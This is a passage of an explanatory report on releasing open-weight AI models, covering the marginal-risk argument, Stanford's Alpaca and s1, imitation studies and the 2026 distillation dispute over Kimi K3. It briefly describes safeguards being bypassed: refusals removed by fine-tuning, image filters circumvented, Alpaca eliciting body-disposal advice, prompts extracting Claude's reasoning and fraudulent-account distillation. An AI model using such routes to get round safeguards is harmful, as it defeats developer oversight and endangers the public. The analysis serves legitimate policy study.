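# Stanford researchers, open AI models and the marginal-risk argument

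## What an open-weight model is and why its release is disputed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can only send it requests. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Companies, academics and governments have argued since 2019 about when a developer should publish the parameters of a capable model, because nobody can take them back afterwards. Researchers at Stanford University have joined that argument by building open models and proposing a method for judging the risk of a release.

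### How developers make a model and what they can publish

Most of the disputed models are foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. In these models, simple processing units pass numbers to one another through many layers of connections. Engineers call the strength of each connection a weight. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights file and suitable software has a working model.

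Training sets the weights in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. For a language model, the task is usually to predict the next word. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model has wide knowledge but does not reliably answer questions.

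Post-training then shapes a model's behaviour and skills. Developers commonly use instruction tuning, which trains the model further on example requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automated check. They also use post-training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Some take a shortcut called distillation, training their model on the outputs of a stronger one.

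Post-training needs far less computing power than pretraining. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can therefore redo its post-training without repeating the pretraining, for example to teach the model medicine or to remove its refusals.

A commercial AI product contains more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Such products often include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get a filter that runs on the company's server.

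Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing it in full. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, set out six levels of access. The examples below come from that paper and show how each developer first released its model.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
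| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer chooses to publish | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Use successive versions as the developer releases them | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Send requests through the developer's website or app | Midjourney |
| Programming interface (API) | Connect their own software to the model and sometimes fine-tune it | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Copy, run and change the weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
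| Fully open | Do all this and also study the training data and code | BigScience's BLOOM |

The policy dispute is mostly about the step from offering a model through an API to letting people download its weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), a 25-author paper led from Princeton and Stanford, put the marginal-risk argument into its best-known form. It defines an "open foundation model" as any foundation model with widely available weights, whether or not the developer also publishes data and code. The paper calls a simple division into open and closed "reductive, but useful", and draws the line at the weights because a developer that releases them gives up exclusive control over the model's use.

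Many people call all of these models "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for models that come with their training data and code, such as EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo and Marin, a project from Stanford researchers that builds its models in public. Such models are "fully open" in this report's terms. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since the company releases much but not all of their data. Licences also vary. DeepSeek's lets people use, change and sell the model freely, while Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and exceed $20 million in revenue. Courts have tested few of these terms, and Kapoor and colleagues describe restrictions on use as hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore.

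### Five properties that set open-weight models apart

Kapoor and colleagues identify five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. Each property has a benefit and a danger, which is a major reason the dispute over releasing these models is hard to settle.

**Broader access.** Once the weights are public, outside researchers, auditors and journalists can directly examine a model they could otherwise use only through its developer's service. So can people with bad intentions, and a registration form does little to keep them out. Hardware is a more serious obstacle. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Renting cloud machines lowers that barrier, and small models run on a personal computer. For the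 largest models, though, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Three of its authors work at Z.AI, which develops open-weight models.

**Users can customize open-weight models more than closed ones.** They can retrain a model, compress it or remove parts of it. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can fine-tune it on their own texts. Users can also fine-tune a model to stop refusing requests, because its refusals depend on weights they can change. Some companies that let customers fine-tune closed models have similar problems. Users can even weaken a model's safeguards without intending to; Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets had this effect.

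A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so that patient records or account details never reach the developer. But a local copy runs without any protections the developer would have applied on its servers. For example, a hosted service can add a hidden watermark to its output to help others recognise AI-made text and images, but a person running the model at home can leave it out.

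**A release cannot be withdrawn.** A developer can ask websites to take the files down, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. Scientists benefit from this permanence, because closed developers regularly retire old models, and after that nobody can repeat experiments that relied on them. However, if testers find a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one.

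By default, the developer of an open-weight model does not see what people do with it. This gives users privacy, and Solaiman and colleagues list surveillance among the concerns about monitored APIs. But it also means the developer cannot notice a pattern of abuse, block an account or trace an attack to its source. Some oversight is still possible because many people use open-weight models through commercial hosting platforms. These platforms know which models they are running and could work with the developers.

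The benefits also depend on what else the developer publishes. A researcher who wants to find out whether a model's bias came from its training data needs that data, not just the weights. A weights-only release therefore carries all five dangers but only part of the scientific benefit. This is one argument for fully open models, although Solaiman warns that code and training details can also help malicious actors build or adapt models.

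### How release became contested

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release it. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment.

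OpenAI then released larger versions in steps until November so that people could study each one before the next came out, a practice it named staged release. Its reasons for two of these releases resemble the argument that Kapoor and colleagues made five years later, because they concerned how much danger the new version would add to what people could already obtain. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters, partly because many others could already train something similar. Before releasing the full model in November, it considered a survey by partners at Cornell University in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, an increase that OpenAI judged to be small.

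OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by the end of the staged release, but it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. It is therefore unclear whether the caution was necessary, but the episode did change how large companies released models. In Solaiman's timeline of releases from 2018 to 2022, they increasingly kept their most powerful models closed after GPT-2, while smaller groups founded on openness continued to publish theirs. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Stanford researchers sought a middle way and recommended independent audits during a staged release. They also suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it if they publish unflattering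 results.

Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, is an example of actual harm from an open-weight model. In 2022, its developer, Stability AI, first offered it through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. The company released the model openly in August, and it became one of the first image generators of its type to reach a wide public. Stability AI had added filters against sexual content, but users with the weights easily bypassed them. Kapoor and colleagues recount that pornography from modified versions soon spread across the internet, some of it resembling real people who had never consented.

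Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA language models in early 2023. Researchers could download the weights if they filled in a form and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. Solaiman had warned weeks earlier that gating a downloadable model is "unreliable as a technical mechanism" because people with access can share the files, though it still creates some barrier. The LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023. In the same month, Stanford researchers used LLaMA as the base for Alpaca, a low-cost model that could follow instructions. After the leak, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to express concern about the company's release strategy.

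### Stanford's role and the two questions at issue

Much of the Stanford work in this debate comes from the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Fei-Fei Li, John Etchemendy, Chris Manning and James Landay founded HAI in 2019. In May 2026 the university announced that it was merging HAI with its data science programme under Landay, who describes openness as the institute's defining commitment in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). CRFM started in August 2021 with more than 175 researchers from over ten departments, and the computer scientist Percy Liang directs it. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), the centre was set up because industry held most of the expertise and computing power, and companies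 often kept back the data and code that others would need to reproduce their models. The centre therefore made open tools for training and evaluating models a major aim. When weighing the 2024 paper's conclusions, it helps to know that CRFM's members already had a stake in openness, as did some of their co-authors, who worked at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face.

The debate is partly about what open models make possible. Supporters expect more competition, better science and more people having a say in how AI behaves, while critics expect the models to help criminals and hostile states. The extent of these benefits and harms depends partly on how cheaply others can build on the published weights and on how much else the developer publishes.

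Kapoor and colleagues propose judging the release of an open-weight model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond a stated baseline. A language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if a web search turns up the same facts, but it may add a good deal if the facts are hard to find and a closed model would have refused to supply them. Anyone who uses this test has to decide whether the baseline is a search engine, a closed model with working safeguards, or the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

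## How Alpaca was built for under $600

On 13 March 2023, a few weeks after Meta first gave researchers access to LLaMA, a team at CRFM announced Alpaca, a small language model that could follow instructions. Five PhD students and three faculty members, including Percy Liang, had built it to give academics a capable model to study. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues explain in *Alpaca* that researchers had no easy access to anything close to text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series. This made it hard to investigate why such models invent facts or repeat stereotypes.

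Building a model like Alpaca requires a strong base model and thousands of instructions with good answers. Stanford got the base model from Meta and paid to use an OpenAI model that could write the examples.

### The recipe step by step

The team started from LLaMA 7B, the smallest of Meta's four LLaMA models, with about 7 billion parameters. As a base model, it needed carefully worded prompts. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) gives the example of asking for a poem. With a base model, a user had to write "Here is a poem about pandas:" and let the model continue the text. An instruction-tuned model also accepts "Write me a poem about pandas!"

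The method for producing examples came from *Self-Instruct*, by Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022). With their labmates at the University of Washington, they wrote 175 varied tasks by hand, each with an instruction and a sample answer. They then showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, had it generate new ones and answer them, and discarded near-duplicates. This produced about 52,000 instructions for around $600, and they trained GPT-3 on the result. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, only 54% were valid in every part.

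Stanford's team reused the 175 seed tasks but replaced plain GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. An earlier result suggested this would help: when Wang and colleagues used text-davinci-003 to rewrite the answers in their own dataset, a GPT-3 model trained on the new answers did 10% better in human ratings. The change also made Alpaca a case of distillation.

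In each request, the Stanford team asked text-davinci-003 for a list of 20 tasks. The model had to vary its verbs, write in English, keep each instruction to one or two sentences and avoid tasks that a text model cannot do, such as drawing a picture. The list began with three randomly chosen seed tasks, and the model wrote the rest, including the answers. According to Stanford's guide to the code, producing tasks in large batches cut the cost significantly. The team also generated only one example for each instruction and dropped Self-Instruct's separate procedure for classification tasks.

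The finished dataset has 52,002 records with three fields each. A copy on Hugging Face includes this one:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | What are the three primary colors? |
| Input | (empty) |
| Output | The three primary colors are red, blue, and yellow. |

The input field holds any text the task refers to, such as an article to summarise, and about 40% of the records use it. The Stanford team warns in its datasheet for the collection, *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, that some instructions make no sense and may have no good answer.

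For the fine-tuning, the training code put each record in a fixed template consisting of a sentence announcing an instruction, the instruction and the answer. LLaMA still learned by predicting text, but the text was now text-davinci-003's answers to requests. The code ran through the dataset three times and adjusted the weights after every 128 examples, about 1,200 times in all. This took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips. The team used no human feedback and did not train the model to refuse harmful requests.

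### What the $600 covers

| Item | Details | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA 7B, from Meta | Free to approved researchers |
| Seed tasks | 175 tasks, from the Self-Instruct team | Free |
| Training examples | 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003, through OpenAI's API | Under $500 |
| Fine-tuning | Three hours on eight rented A100 chips | Under $100 |
| Total | | Under $600 |

Most of the money went on the examples. The total excludes the researchers' time, whatever OpenAI spent on developing text-davinci-003, and Meta's pretraining. Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24 chip-hours, while pretraining LLaMA 7B took 82,432 on the same type of chip, according to *LLaMA* (2023). Stanford's figures imply a rate of roughly $4 per chip-hour, at which Meta's run would have cost about $340,000, excluding failed experiments and salaries.

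The $600 therefore covers only the last step, for someone who already has the base model and can query a stronger one. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), Tatsunori Hashimoto, the professor who led the project, attributed much of Alpaca's performance to LLaMA and called the base model "still a key bottleneck".

### How good Alpaca was

The team compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 on a test set of 252 instructions from the Self-Instruct project, on topics such as email, social media and programming. The five student authors read pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which, and chose the better one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

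This result is weaker evidence of equality than it looks. The judges had built one of the two models. The wins add up to only 179, and the team does not account for the other 73 instructions, some of which may have been ties. With so few comparisons, chance alone could move the win rate by about seven percentage points in either direction. Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* acknowledges that the team trained only one model of each size, so it could not tell how much the results would vary between training runs. Taori and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary and limited in scale and diversity.

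Alpaca did less well in a larger test two months later. For *AlpacaFarm*, a follow-up from the same group, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to compare answers to 805 instructions. The workers preferred Alpaca to text-davinci-003 in 40.7% of cases. They preferred the original LLaMA 7B to text-davinci-003 in only 6.5%, so fine-tuning had greatly improved the model, even if it didn't match text-davinci-003. A version trained on 10,000 of the 52,000 examples did about as well as Alpaca, at 44.3%, so Stanford could probably have spent much less on data.

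Alpaca also made plain factual errors, and made things up more often than its developers expected from text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the capital has been Dodoma since 1974. It could write fluent misinformation on request.

AlpacaFarm's main purpose was to make research on human feedback cheaper. It lets researchers use GPT-4 and other OpenAI models to compare pairs of answers, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of paying people. AlpacaFarm uses 13 simulated judges with different habits and reverses a quarter of their verdicts at random. The simulation ranked models and training methods in almost the same order as human judges did. Without the added variation, it did not reproduce a problem that appeared with real people, in which too much training on the feedback made a model worse.

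The group used the same idea in AlpacaEval, a public ranking in which a language model judges how often a system's answers beat those of a reference model. Other laboratories soon adopted it. In August 2023, *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta researchers, cited the ranking as evidence for a new way of producing training examples. Such scores call for some caution because both the crowdworkers and the simulated judges in AlpacaFarm tended to prefer longer answers. One method that raised a model's win rate also increased the average length of its answers from 278 to 570 characters.

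### What the team released and why

Stanford published the 52,000 examples, the code that generated them, and the code and settings for the fine-tuning. It also opened a demo website where anyone could talk to the model. It held back Alpaca's weights at first and asked Meta for guidance, because the weights were a modified copy of Meta's.

Stanford later published Alpaca's weights without distributing LLaMA. It released a file that contains only the differences between the two models' weights, so a user has to obtain LLaMA separately and combine it with the file.

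The case for release was mainly scientific. A standard dataset, model and code would let researchers run controlled comparisons and look for ways to fix the faults of instruction-following models. Taori and colleagues recognised that their recipe would also show people what was feasible and let more of them, including bad actors, create harmful models. But they thought this knowledge might also prompt academics to work on defences, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

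The team then argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add "minimal further risk", because the recipe was so simple. This early marginal-risk argument has a weak baseline. It treats the recipe as already public, although the team was publishing it in the same announcement, and so takes for granted the step that most needed a defence. The argument is stronger if others would soon have done the same. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that "the race was on" to instruction-tune LLaMA as soon as it came out.

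The team barred commercial use for three reasons:

- LLaMA's licence allowed only non-commercial use, and Alpaca inherited that condition.
- OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.
- The team had not designed adequate safety measures for general use.

Only the third reason concerns danger to the public. The project's documents also give inconsistent terms for the data. The licence listed in the guide to the code forbids commercial use, while the two listed in the datasheet and the model card permit it. The datasheet separately rules out commercial uses that compete with OpenAI.

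### Why the demo closed after eight days

The demo had protections that the downloadable files lacked. OpenAI's moderation service screened it for harmful content, its output carried a hidden watermark, and users had to accept terms that excluded commercial use. The team acknowledged that people could avoid these protections by training their own model, or by using the weights if the team released them.

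Stanford closed the demo on 21 March. In an update to the announcement, the team cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and said the demo had mostly achieved its goal of spreading the research.

Several news outlets instead blamed hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. AI Business' *That Was Fast* does so in its headline, although the CRFM statement it quotes does not mention hallucination. Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* concedes that there was no word about exactly what went wrong. TechSpot's *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns* reads the remark about filters as code for "the internet ruined our model". Hallucination is unlikely to have been the main reason, since the team had described the problem and given the Tanzania example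 when it launched the demo.

In May, a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald reported that Moussa Doumbouya, a Stanford researcher, had got the system to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught and to write comments supporting Adolf Hitler's views. In a private chat, Doumbouya compared distributing the technology publicly to "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". Hashimoto told the Times that the team had become increasingly worried about misuse outside research. His comment is consistent with the earlier statement about filters, but it emphasizes danger more and does not mention cost.

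Closing the website removed the only version of Alpaca with a filter and a watermark, but the data and code stayed online. By 2 April, more than 2,400 GitHub users had made their own copies of the code, according to The Stanford Daily, and Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* lists almost 4,000 copies as of May 2026. With so many copies, the team could no longer withdraw the recipe, though these figures don't measure how many people trained a model.

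### What Alpaca showed about control

Meta's control over LLaMA depended on an application form and a licence, but the weights soon leaked, which made the form easy to avoid. Alpaca then showed how little it cost to give the model an ability it had largely lacked at release. Meta had reason to expect this, because *LLaMA* describes a brief experiment in which instruction tuning raised the largest model's score on a broad knowledge test from 63.4% to 68.9%. But a developer that knows others can improve its model still can't decide which abilities they add. A safety test of a base model before release may therefore miss what the model can do a few weeks later.

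Cheaper methods followed almost immediately. In late March 2023, Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, published Alpaca-LoRA, which uses a technique called LoRA to train a small set of additional weights instead of changing all of them. Stanford's guide estimates that LoRA cuts the memory needed for fine-tuning from 112 gigabytes to about 28. Running Alpaca-LoRA took even less memory, and it worked on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card. Hobbyists had already run LLaMA itself on one, very slowly, before Alpaca came out. If a model runs on hardware like this, its developer cannot supervise use by controlling access to large servers.

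The licence did restrain some people. Stanford withheld its weights while it waited for Meta, and told others not to use Alpaca commercially. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, calls it ironic that conscientious researchers would obey Meta's rules while bad actors used the leaked files. An anonymous user with a copy on a home computer has few reasons to comply, unlike a company with a reputation and assets to lose.

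Meta's broader release of Llama 2 in July 2023 did not make enforcement much easier. Users had to accept an acceptable use policy, but Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) warned that the rules could be hard to enforce once the model was out. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* later reported finding no public case of Meta enforcing its Llama terms. Meta may have enforced them privately, but it did not answer the publication's questions.

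OpenAI could not fully control text-davinci-003 either, although it had never released the model's weights. Anyone who paid for the API could collect the model's answers and train another model on them. In a comment reproduced in the LessWrong post *Alpaca: A Strong Open Source Instruction Following Model*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a company selling broad access to its model was giving away its "business crown jewels", because competitors could nearly clone it without collecting their own training examples. He added that no court had tested whether a company could stop others from selling such an imitation. Keeping weights secret therefore protects a model less than it seems to. How much less depends on whether a model trained on another's answers acquires its abilities or mostly its style.

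## What a cheap copy of a stronger model acquires

Alpaca and similar models led many people in the technology industry to believe that closed models would soon have no advantage. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model, which was trained to imitate ChatGPT, reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If such claims were right, a company that kept its weights secret would stay ahead only for as long as its rivals needed to collect some of its model's answers and fine-tune a model on them.

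That conclusion depends on what the second model learns. A model has copied another's style if its answers have the same length, layout and confident tone, and it has copied an ability if it also correctly answers questions that its training examples did not cover. People comparing two answers notice style immediately, but they have to check the facts or know the subject to judge ability.

### The Berkeley imitation study

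Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this difference in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), two months after Alpaca came out. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of conversations with ChatGPT. Others had already put these conversations online, so the team did not have to query ChatGPT. About 50,000 of them came from ShareGPT, a website where users posted their chats.

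About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers were surprised at first by how good the imitators seemed.

On tests with right and wrong answers, however, the imitators did no better than the base models, and sometimes worse. This was true of every test, covering general knowledge, programming and factual questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31 percent.

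| Base model | Before imitation | After training on general ChatGPT conversations | After training on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made both models less accurate. For the last column, the team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers. Training on these closed almost two thirds of the gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. Copying one specific skill was therefore much easier than copying ChatGPT as a whole.

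The imitators picked up ChatGPT's style far more completely. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, plain LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the imitator with the most training data did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT was asked the same question again, it repeated the list format 83% of the time. In one example, a question about a machine-learning technique, the imitator produced the same kind of overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT, but its content was completely wrong. The similar style helps explain the crowdworkers' high ratings. It is also a reason for caution about Alpaca's near-tie with text-davinci-003, which was likewise based on people's preferences.

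Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already knows. Their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than a pretraining dataset. Using a larger base model steadily improved the results, while adding imitation data did not. Training a model on answers it has no basis for knowing may even teach it to guess.

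The study tested only simple fine-tuning on collected answers, so it did not prove that imitation can't work. The researchers noted that a developer might get further by also using the stronger model to give feedback during training. They also said a developer could close the gap with a far larger and more varied set of answers, or with a better base model. Open-weight developers released such base models within two years.

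### How s1 learned to reason from 1,000 examples

In early 2025 a team led from Stanford used one of these stronger models to build s1, a newer type of model called a reasoning model. It writes out its working at length before it answers, and usually does better on hard problems when it writes more. OpenAI had popularised the approach with o1 but had not published its method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get a similar result. Their co-authors included Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who had both worked on Alpaca.

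The team collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and an answer for each. It then cut the collection to 1,000 in three steps:

1. It removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581.
2. It removed every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496.
3. It drew questions from 50 subject areas, favouring those with longer reasoning.

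The base model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

The team also used a technique it called budget forcing to control how long the model worked on a problem. When the model produced a stop signal, the software could block it and add the word "Wait", so the model continued and often checked its work. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then reread the word after the added "Wait" and corrected the count to three.

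| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the base | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

On both mathematics tests, s1 outscored o1-preview, an early version of o1, but not o1 itself. Its lead over o1-preview on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, was about four problems. On the science questions, s1 scored well below o1-preview, possibly because they demand more specialist knowledge, which 1,000 examples can hardly supply.

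Style alone is unlikely to explain these gains, because each AIME answer is a whole number that is either right or wrong. But a reasoning model's way of working can itself improve its results. A model that has acquired the habit of trying an approach, checking it and starting again will solve more problems, provided it knows enough mathematics to carry out the steps.

Qwen had learned that mathematics before the Stanford team trained it. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining on trillions of tokens had already taught the model to reason, and that their examples "just" activated this ability. Two of their results fit this explanation. Their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the answers in the 1,000 examples correct, so the model can't have improved simply by absorbing right answers. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, but when the team capped the length of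 both models' reasoning, the resulting model scored 53.3% on AIME against 50% for the one trained on 1,000, a difference that chance could explain. The choice of examples did matter, since a model trained on 1,000 picked at random scored only 36.7%.

The team did not repeat the experiment on a weak base model, so its explanation remains a hypothesis, although the Berkeley results give it some support. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the explanation more firmly, saying the result reveals that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

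Like Alpaca's $600, the 26 minutes cover only the last step. They leave out Alibaba's work on Qwen, Google's work on Gemini and the cost of generating 59,000 worked answers. But Stanford paid nothing for Qwen, the most expensive ingredient, because Alibaba had published the weights.

The stronger model can also be open. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that for the follow-up, s1.1, the team replaced Gemini's reasoning with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. R1's weights are open, so anyone with enough hardware can generate examples from it without an account that a developer might close.

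### The allegations about Kimi K3

In 2026 distillation became the subject of a diplomatic dispute. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In a blind test, developers preferred it to every leading US model for front-end web programming, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

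Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between methods to avoid detection, and that it had obtained export-controlled Nvidia servers. The Japanese site PC Watch's *好調の中国AI「Kimi K3」に米政府が待った、Fable蒸留の疑い* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies that steal American technology this way could face sanctions or be put on the US trade blacklist. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that AI researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

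In February, months before K3, Anthropic attributed to Moonshot over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes the targets as coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision and computer control.

In September Anthropic published a second set of claims. It said Moonshot had conducted more than 23 million exchanges through 5,380 fraudulent accounts between May and July, according to *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, so that people who thought they were using Kimi received Claude's answers.

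China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The second point is fair but incomplete. Alpaca and s1 were both openly trained on the output of closed American models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate training method. Anthropic objects to covert, unauthorised copying on an industrial scale, usually through fake accounts.

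### How to tell distillation from independent progress

Anthropic's account records, if accurate, show that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but not how much K3 learned from them. The period from May to July extends past K3's launch, and answers collected after the launch cannot have shaped the launched model. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, and outsiders cannot inspect the records.

In January, users noticed that an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. This suggests that its training data contained Claude's output, but doesn't show how the output got there. People post chatbot conversations online, as the Berkeley team found with ChatGPT, and a developer can collect them along with the rest of the web.

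Another clue is that K3 trailed US models much further on cyberattack tests than on general ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that distillation may explain this, because Anthropic blocks advanced cyberattack requests, leaving few answers to copy. The Berkeley study somewhat supports this argument, since its imitators improved only on the kinds of question their training data covered. But a company that put more effort into ordinary programming than into hacking would produce the same pattern.

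A controlled experiment that trained the same base model with and without Claude's answers would be far more informative. Outsiders can run this kind of test on s1 because Stanford published the examples and code and anyone can download the base model. For K3, they would need Moonshot's training data and a record of how Moonshot used it, and they can't recover either from the weights.

A developer can also combine distillation with independent progress. The results from Berkeley and Stanford make it unlikely that copied answers alone could produce a model as capable as K3, which also needed a strong base. Copied answers could still have improved its post-training considerably. The alleged 23 million exchanges are more than 200 times the roughly 100,000 ChatGPT outputs in the Berkeley team's general dataset, so the weak results of 2023 are little guide to what copying on this scale can achieve.

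### How far closed weights contain a model's abilities

Keeping weights secret still gives considerable protection, because nobody else can run the model itself or retrain it to drop its refusals. Imitators have to wait until the original is available, and Gudibande and colleagues expect a copy's abilities to remain roughly limited by those of the model it imitates. Abilities that a developer successfully blocks are also much harder to copy, because they rarely appear in the model's answers.

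Keeping a model's weights secret gives much weaker protection to skills that every customer can see in its outputs. Someone with a strong base model can train it on those outputs, and open-weight releases have made strong base models widely available. A company therefore achieves less by keeping its weights closed when other companies publish good models.

Developers can try to control access to a model's answers as well as its weights. Stanford could build s1 from Gemini because Google's service returned the model's reasoning along with its answers. Anthropic tries to protect Claude's reasoning, but reports that some laboratories write prompts designed to extract it. Closing accounts has limited effect because, according to Anthropic, proxy services open thousands of accounts under false identities and resellers sell saved conversations. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against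 Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricting access may work better, but it also shuts out most legitimate users.

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights therefore depends on the ability in question. It is lower for a skill that a closed model freely demonstrates, because others may soon acquire that skill anyway, and it can be much higher for a skill that closed developers block effectively.

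A safety test of the published model can miss abilities that others soon add, as with Alpaca. Before releasing weights, a developer should therefore also test a version fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers.

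## RedPajama and the open reproduction of training data

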